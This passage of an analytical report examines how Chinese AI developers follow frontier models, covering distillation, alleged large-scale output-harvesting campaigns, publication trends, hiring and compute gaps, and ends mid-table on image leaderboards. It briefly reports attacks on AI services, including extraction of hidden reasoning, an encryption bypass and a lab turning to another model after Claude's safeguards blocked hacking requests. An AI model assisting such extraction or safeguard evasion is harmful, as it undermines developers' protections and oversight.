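The same T applies to the student. With T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%, so the less likely words count for more in the loss.

None of this works through a paid service, because the developer does not give customers the probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter. A customer can only collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune a student to predict them:

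loss = −Σ ln q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1)

In this version, x is the question, y_t is token t of the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. In the example, the customer would usually see just the word "Canberra". A customer who asked the same question repeatedly could estimate the percentages from how often each word appeared, but "Melbourne" would appear only once in 50 answers on average. In a long answer, almost every token follows text that will never occur again, so the customer sees only one sample at each position. Averaged over many answers, this loss pushes the student in the same direction as the first loss, but with more noise, so the student needs more text to learn the same amount.

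Reasoning models add another obstacle, because developers of closed models hide the intermediate steps or show only a summary. A student model that sees only a maths problem and its final answer learns little about how to get from one to the other. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert considers answers without the reasoning very hard to train on. He also suspects that fear of distillation led Google to stop showing its Gemini models' reasoning.

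*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, showing some a teacher's exact reasoning and others summaries of it. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students with the exact reasoning did better.

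A thief who has the weights can see every probability the model assigns and every step of its reasoning, so a stolen model is more useful for training another model than the same model behind a paid service.

### How much computing power does it save?

DeepSeek showed how well the second form can work when the reasoning is visible. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, including the reasoning. Epoch AI lists the results:

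| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

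The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on competition maths. It uses nearly as many weights per token as R1, but R1's total of 671 billion weights is 21 times the student's. Even the 7-billion-weight student beat the 39.2% that DeepSeek's much larger chat model V3 scored on AIME. Ho estimates that distilling R1 takes only around 4 billion tokens of text, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

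Small student models lose the most on harder tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH and 44 points lower on AIME, the harder test. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad set of abilities.

Ho converts scores like these into computing power by estimating how much more ordinary training a model would have needed to do as well without a teacher. For the Qwen models, the estimate is several times more based on GPQA-Diamond and hundreds of times more, or even higher, based on MATH. Ho distrusts such a large difference between two tests and looks for evidence that covers a wider range of skills.

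Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 used distillation along with other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI also used distillation to make its "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially when they have to recall facts.

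Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut the computing power needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not ten-fold, though he describes the evidence as patchy. Of the two cases, one shows a saving in training text and the other in model size, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Ten-fold is the relevant comparison because Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

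Savings from distillation narrow the gap only to the extent that the leader doesn't get them too. Leaders also distil their own models, with full access to the models' probabilities and reasoning. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from Opus models inside the company. This shows that a student model can overtake its teacher, though Lambert thinks it unlikely that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier this way.

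### What American companies allege

When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, according to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include the OpenAI answers in V3's training data.

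Anthropic has published more numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. An exchange is a request and the model's response. In June, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million to people affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much higher:

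| Company | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

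These figures are all minimums. The September column totals about 190 million, but it cannot be added to the others because Alibaba's two periods overlap.

In the February cases, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks by itself. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

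By September, Anthropic was reporting broader uses of Claude than copying its answers. It said Alibaba had used reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train three generations of Qwen models, and had also used Claude to build training software and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had used Claude to judge its models' outputs, filter training data and write tasks with solutions. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's responses and kept at least some of those responses for training. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to the amount of useful training data.

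Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check the counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cites more than 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts from Anthropic's February and June disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to its October 2026 report on the subject. The companion labels these figures allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a further reason for them.

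The evidence for a more recent accusation is thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an effort since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

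Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026) had no reply from Alibaba either, but their article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common technique across the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress. Anthropic and SCSP also describe distillation as standard practice and object only to doing it without permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are in turn building products on Chinese open models, which they can do openly because the Chinese developers published the weights.

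### How much of the closeness does it explain?

Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it is crucial to the Chinese companies' success. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little training material of its own. A few good answers from the leading model can then produce a quick improvement. An example is a set of research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead.

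The amount of data is large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Ai2's comparable fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert thought they would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, but the total is close to the 4 billion tokens that Ho considers enough to distil R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which is 10% to 25% of the amount of text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

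Lambert replies that the volume of outputs is a poor guide to their value. Interconnects describes many cases in which answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. The teams building Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Choosing the questions is also hard. If the strongest model is often not the best teacher, access to the latest closed model is worth less than it seems.

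Lambert's other main argument is that text from Claude cannot replace the attempts a model makes at each task during reinforcement learning. The model in training has to make these attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the computing power. Lambert lists the training stages of two leading Chinese models. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on examples and then ran reinforcement learning on programming, images, reasoning and long tasks. Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5 and then put it through three successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Distillation mainly supplies the examples for fine-tuning, and Lambert expects its share of the final result to keep shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

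Anthropic's September findings weaken this argument somewhat. A follower's model has to make its own attempts, but another model can write the tasks and grade the results, and Anthropic describes Chinese companies using Claude for both. Lambert dismissed earlier reports of this kind because the numbers were small and grading by a model is unreliable. The numbers are larger now, but Anthropic does not break them down by purpose, so it is unclear how much of the grading was used to train a finished model.

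The other side of the dispute makes bolder claims with less detail. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September it added that distillation had produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, and that the gains spread to subjects hardly mentioned in the exchanges. It gave no figures for these experiments. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which could be true whether distillation's share was small or large.

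Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the clearest account of how a modest amount of distillation could have a large effect. The venture capital firm argues that a developer with a strong base model still faces an expensive search for the training that makes it good at programming or agentic tasks. Outputs from a stronger model show the developer what the result should look like, which makes closing the remaining gap to the frontier much cheaper. Sequoia also credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models, so it does not attribute their whole position to distillation. Sequoia and Lambert both think distillation gives a follower a good start on a new skill, but they disagree about how much expensive work remains after that.

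R1 is a useful test because it brought followers unusually close to the frontier. In SCSP's chart of ECI scores, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points in November 2025. R1-Zero matched o1 on science questions without any examples of reasoning to learn from, which suggests that R1 did not depend on distilling OpenAI's hidden reasoning. V3 may have learned something from the OpenAI answers in its web data, but the large improvement came after V3.

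Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to either model. Older Claude models could have contributed.

Followers also did not clearly speed up as the alleged campaigns grew, and their average time to match stayed at about seven months. This is weak evidence, because most models trained on the exchanges from May to July would have come out later. Kimi K3.1 Pro did come out later and caught up faster, but on an index that has usually shown shorter lags. SCSP warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate a developer's own progress from what it gained through distillation. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, mainly credit other causes, including better access to chips and teams that concentrate on a single model.

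### From computing power to months

Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect of distillation as a number of months. Ho's estimate is in computing power, but it can be converted into time with a few assumptions. Suppose distillation cuts the computing power needed for a certain level by a factor k, and that a follower without it would have to wait until better algorithms and more chips made up the difference. If these together multiply the follower's effective computing power by G each year, then

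delay without distillation = 12 × ln k ÷ ln G months

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of the computing power needed every eight months, which makes G about 2.8 if the follower's supply of chips stays the same. G is 5.7 if the follower also doubles the computing power it uses each year, and 11.3 if it quadruples it. Several-fold could mean a factor of three or of six, the upper limit from Olmo 3:

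| Saving from distillation | Same computing power each year | Doubles each year | Quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold on all training | 20.7 months | 12.4 months | 8.9 months |
| Threefold on all training | 12.7 months | 7.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Sixfold on half the training | 6.2 months | 3.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Sixfold on 15% of the training | 1.5 months | 0.9 months | 0.7 months |

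The first two rows come closest to what Ho has in mind, a distilled model that does as well as one given several times more training. The last two rows assume that distillation reduces the computing power needed for the later stages of training but not for the base model. Reasoning training took up about 15% of R1's computing power, and newer models probably spend a larger share on it. If half the computing power went into the later stages and distillation cut that half to a sixth, the total would fall from 100 to 58, a reduction by a factor of only 1.7.

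If the first two rows of the table are right, followers that now take seven months to match a frontier model would take at least a year without distillation. That is probably too long, because a follower without access to Claude or GPT could generate more training data with its own models or learn from another company's open-weight model, whose probabilities and reasoning are fully visible. The eight-month halving time also describes the years up to 2023, and if algorithms now improve faster, every figure in the table should be smaller. Distillation seems most likely to save followers a few months, but the uncertainty about what it replaces is larger than that estimate.

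### Has the crackdown slowed followers?

American developers made distillation harder during 2026. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and improved its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own benchmark, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation in 54.0% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders may find methods that the benchmark does not cover.

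There are early signs that the measures work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people who know the companies' plans, reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One of these people attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claims that a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size.

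Moonshot slowed down too, according to a person familiar with the company. It responded by starting to train on the outputs of Google's and Meta's latest models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic had already seen Z.ai do something similar. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. A crackdown by one or two developers therefore reduces distillation less than the drop in their own figures suggests, as long as rivals can still train on another good enough model.

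It will be hard to tell how much delay the crackdown causes, because on 19 November the United States also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The largest delays in the reports come from that rule. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. The same rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Ahmed's nine-month forecast combines the effects of the crackdown, the chip rule and the state of China's own chips.

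If followers slow down, stealing a model becomes more valuable. For example, if the time to match rose from seven months to nine and set-up took a month, a theft on release day would save eight months instead of six. Measures that keep rivals from learning through the paid service would therefore give them a stronger reason to steal the weights.

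## How much comes from published ideas, hired researchers and computing power?

If distillation stopped completely, followers could still learn from leaders by reading research papers, building on models that other companies have published, and hiring leaders' former employees. All of this shortens the lag, but leaders benefit from it too. The clearest reason followers stay behind is that they have less computing power.

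Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares the causes by asking whether each one helps the leader or the follower more. A new training method narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it. If the method halves the computing power that everyone needs, a leader with ten times as much computing power as its follower still has ten times as much.

### Papers, base models and training data

In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Rivals who read a paper like this can skip the failed experiments that came before the successful one.

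A follower can also skip pretraining by starting from a published base model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter account of conversations in Beijing in early 2026, describes this as a common strategy. People in the industry said that Chinese companies take a strong base model from DeepSeek and concentrate on the later stages of training. One said that colleagues could experiment for months and still do worse than if they had waited for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem also reports unverified claims that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek-V3 and that Z.ai built GLM-5 on DeepSeek-V3.2.

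Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it did a lot of pretraining itself. It made K2.5 by training its own Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to a description by the chip company Nvidia that AI Proem also cites. DeepSeek used about as many tokens, all of them text, to train V3 from scratch. In April 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai both reached about GPT-5's level without waiting for DeepSeek, which released V4 Pro shortly afterwards.

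Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories shortly after that release, doubts that DeepSeek serves as a base for the others. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he tells Shao that the other laboratories test DeepSeek's published ideas and find that some do not improve their own models. The best design depends on a developer's chips, its training data and how it plans to run the finished model. A follower that reads about a new technique therefore still has to pay for experiments to learn whether it works.

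Followers may also buy some of the leaders' training data. Unnamed sources told AI Proem that a leading American company might pay a supplier around $10 million for expert-labelled examples that the supplier couldn't sell to anyone else for one or two months. Chinese companies could then buy part of the set for roughly $1 million to $2 million. If this is right, a follower with equally good researchers would still be months behind, because it has to wait for the data, buy it and train on it.

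### Knowing that something works

A follower can gain a lot just from learning that a method works. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister's 1954 record. OpenAI revealed few details of how it trained o1, but the results showed that reinforcement learning could make a model reason much better. Several rivals then focused on the same approach and had reasoning models within months.

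Lambert describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers. They can see what a finished product has to do, so they can concentrate on building a good, cheap version of it. Lambert expects OpenAI to keep finding new approaches and does not expect Chinese companies to do so as often.

Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent less than a tenth of that time working out the method and the rest turning it into a product. A team of academics also nearly matched the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design.

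Rivals can learn of a breakthrough before a company releases the model. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned both leaks of milestones by insiders and a culture of boasting about new abilities. Such leaks would matter more if companies stopped releasing their best models. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep a model in-house if it could do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release.

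### Leaders publish less than they did

Google DeepMind now holds back some of its generative AI papers for six months. The Financial Times first reported this in April 2025, along with stricter internal reviews meant to stop competitors from benefiting, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. One Google researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

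A six-month delay in publication is about as long as rivals take to match a frontier model. If Google started using a technique as soon as the paper was ready, a follower that learned of it from the published paper and then trained a model for three months would be nine months behind.

Industry-wide figures suggest the same, though less clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded more than 11% of AI papers in 2020, and that this share has since fallen by about a seventh. But other researchers now engage more with industry-funded papers. Large companies also depend less on conferences for attention, so some of the missing papers may have appeared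 elsewhere.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Developers disclosed especially little about training data and computing power. The index also changed its questions and its list of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

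### Leaders read followers' papers too

DeepSeek has published many of its techniques, including GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Leading companies can read these papers and try the techniques on far more chips than DeepSeek has. Ho points out that leading companies still follow the academic literature, and that a follower's work is especially easy to copy if its models are open.

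Because leaders now publish less, they may learn more from followers' papers than followers learn from theirs. Followers do not reveal everything either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential publishers of open weights, average only 30 points in Wan and colleagues' index.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to examine what would happen if every developer published all its findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, and any discovery would speed them all up equally. If developers could keep research private, they would again have a reason to try to get ahead.

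Ho also doubts that shared knowledge can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. One economic study of other industries found that a firm's market value rises 2% to 3% when companies with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That is a modest benefit, though market value is not the same as capability.

Followers help each other when they publish their work. When DeepSeek publishes a good method, Moonshot and Z.ai can use it without having to invent it, so the first open-weight model to match a frontier model can arrive sooner.

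### People who take their knowledge with them

Researchers know things that never appear in a paper, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. Two companies illustrate how far this knowledge can take a new developer. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on its 2020 model GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped create Meta's LLaMA model, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind.

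Five months after its founding, Mistral published a small model that beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size on Mistral's own tests. But Mistral was not the first to match GPT-4 or any of the later frontier models. Anthropic matched GPT-4 within a year of GPT-4's release, three years after Anthropic was founded, and later became a leader. It had raised far more money for computing power than Mistral. Experienced founders helped both companies build good models quickly, but reaching the frontier also required computing power.

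Meta fell behind despite having the chips. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored only 132.7 on the ECI in April 2025. Lambert blames internal politics, with executives competing to show that their contribution had raised the benchmark scores. That summer, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including people who had worked on reasoning models.

In April 2026, Meta released a closed model at least as good as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Meta gained more than 20 points in a year, while the frontier rose by 14. This is the best sign that hiring can shorten a lag, although Meta also reorganised its research and could give the new staff plenty of computing power. The same people would probably achieve less at a follower without that much computing power.

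Most of the job moves that researchers have counted were between leading companies. Nolan reports that the British firm Zeki Data analysed 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

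In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to Zeki. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki used public information, so it may have missed some staff. Its figures suggest that hiring spreads knowledge among the leaders more than it helps companies further behind.

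Leaders can also pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Some researchers return to China after studying or working abroad. Yang Zhilin took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and worked with Google's and Meta's AI researchers before founding Moonshot in Beijing. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

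DeepSeek depends much less on returnees. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Staff who moved back from the United States can therefore explain only part of DeepSeek's speed.

### Hiring an expert and stealing files

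A company may hire a rival's researchers and benefit from their experience, but it may not take the rival's trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

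xAI tried again and lost in June. Lin ruled that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Much of what a researcher knows can therefore reach a rival legally.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, began founding another, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

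A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would do so, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

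Ding, a former Google engineer, was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

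The theft probably did not speed up the development of any Chinese model, since Ding's own company was still at an early stage. Plans for a supercomputer are also of limited use without access to the chips to build one.

### Training takes months

A follower that understood a leader's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which Ho assumes takes about three months. The frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, so it would gain 3.5 points in that time. Followers have recently taken about seven months to match a frontier model. Training would account for three of those months, and working out the method, running experiments and preparing the release would take the other four.

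The three-month minimum applies to a follower that has to train a new base model and starts only when the leader releases its own. A rival that has already started can catch up sooner. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after its release, far too little time to build a model in response. DeepSeek needed less than 12 days of computing for R1's reinforcement learning because it already had a base model.

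Copying does not remove the need for experiments either. Z.ai and another Chinese company, MiniMax, spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from leaders, they could save most of that computing power.

The time between a follower's releases adds to the wait. Suppose each new model matches everything the leader had released at least b months earlier, and the follower releases one every T months. A frontier model then has to become b months old and wait for the follower's next release, which takes another half-interval on average:

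average time to match = b + T ÷ 2

Moonshot expects its interval to double to a year if it loses its foreign computing power, which would raise T from 6 to 12 months. That would add three months to the average wait for a Moonshot model, even if b stayed the same. With fewer chips, b would probably grow too.

The wait for the first match from any Chinese company might grow by less. If four companies each released a model every six months at evenly spaced times, a new one would come out every six weeks. Doubling each company's interval would then add about three weeks to the average wait. But in April 2026, four companies reached GPT-5's level within 17 days of each other. If their releases keep coming close together, the extra wait will be nearer three months.

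### The gap in computing power

In 2025, Anthropic had ten times as much computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. Leading companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so they can test more ideas before choosing what to put into a model. Some ideas, including the Transformer, also save a larger share of the computing power needed in larger training runs.

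A company with few chips has a strong reason to find efficient methods, and it loses less if a training run with a risky design fails. But the Transformer, reasoning models and the discovery that models improve predictably with more computing power all came from Google and OpenAI, so Ho thinks leaders are more likely than followers to find the next big improvement.

US export controls keep the gap wide. The government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. DeepSeek used H800s for R1. The government restricted sales of the H800 too in 2023. Chinese companies have also obtained chips through smugglers and rented them in foreign data centres.

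The rule of 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% within weeks, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. If American developers rent the chips that Chinese companies have to give up, the rule will help leaders as well as slow followers.

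Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap in computing power has not changed much, which would explain why the lag has stayed roughly constant. Ho expects it to remain or grow over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips and China cannot yet make enough good ones. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

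### What makes up for having fewer chips?

Followers are closer to the frontier than a ten-fold shortage of computing power would suggest. Effective computing power is the amount a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Let E be the leader's effective computing power divided by the follower's, and G the factor by which the leader's grows each year. If capability depends only on effective computing power, then

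backward lag = 12 × ln E ÷ ln G months

If methods are equally good, a ten-fold gap in computing power gives E = 10. The table uses the same assumption as the earlier distillation calculation, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months. The last column shows how large E must be to produce a six-month lag, which is Epoch AI's stricter estimate for early 2026.

| Leader's computing power | G | Lag from a ten-fold gap | E for a six-month lag |
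|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.8 | 27 months | 1.7 |
| Doubles each year | 5.7 | 16 months | 2.4 |
| Quadruples each year | 11.3 | 11 months | 3.4 |

The lags of 11 to 27 months already assume that followers know everything the leaders know, so papers, leaks and hired researchers cannot explain why the real lag is shorter. To be only six months behind, followers must make up a further factor of three to six in some other way.

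Distillation could supply much of that, if Ho is right that it cuts the computing power needed several-fold. Followers' own inventions also help until leaders adopt them. DeepSeek-V2 came out 21 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and matched it with about a twentieth of the training operations. At the assumed rate of progress, a saving that large should have taken 35 months.

The ten-fold figure may also overstate the gap in computing power for training. It compares everything Anthropic spends on computing, including the cost of serving its customers, with the spending of two of the smaller Chinese companies. A follower can also put a larger share of its chips into a single model. If the leader has only three times as much computing power for training and doubles it each year, a follower with equally good methods would be 7.6 months behind, which is close to the observed lag.

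Shared knowledge matters in either case. If followers' methods were a year behind the leaders', E would be 2.8 times as large, and the lag would grow by 5 to 12 months. Leaders could cause part of that delay by publishing less and keeping their staff, but they could still read what followers publish.

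## Are image, video and protein models matched faster?

Rivals do not consistently match image, video and protein models faster than language models. Closed rivals have matched the best image models in an average of four months, but open-weight models took about 11, compared with about seven for open-weight language models. In video, open-weight models took 5 to 11 months. Rivals published approximate equivalents of two famous Google DeepMind protein models within eight months, though a full match for the second may have taken 21. All of these models cost far less to train than a leading language model, so money alone cannot explain how long rivals take to match them.

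### Images

A picture has no correct answer to check it against, so testers ask people to choose. Two models receive the same prompt, and a voter picks the better image without knowing which model made it. The votes produce an Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess:

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the leader 64% of the time.

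The table covers eight models that set a new high on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, using scores from September 2026. A follower counts as a match if it scores at least as high. The waits are in whole months because the leaderboard gives only the month of release.

| Leader | First shown | Score | First closed rival to match | Months | First open-weight match | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
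| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | April 2022 | 542 | no data | – | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | 8 |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 776 | Midjourney v6 (874) | 3 | Playground v2.5 (776) | 5 |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | FLUX.1 [pro] (890) | 8 | Infinity 8B (874) | 14 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] (Black Forest Labs) | August 2024 | 890 | Imagen 3 (915) | 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (944) | 13 |
| GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | March 2025 | 1010 | Seedream 4.0 (1028) | 6 | Ideogram 4.0 (1011) | 15 |
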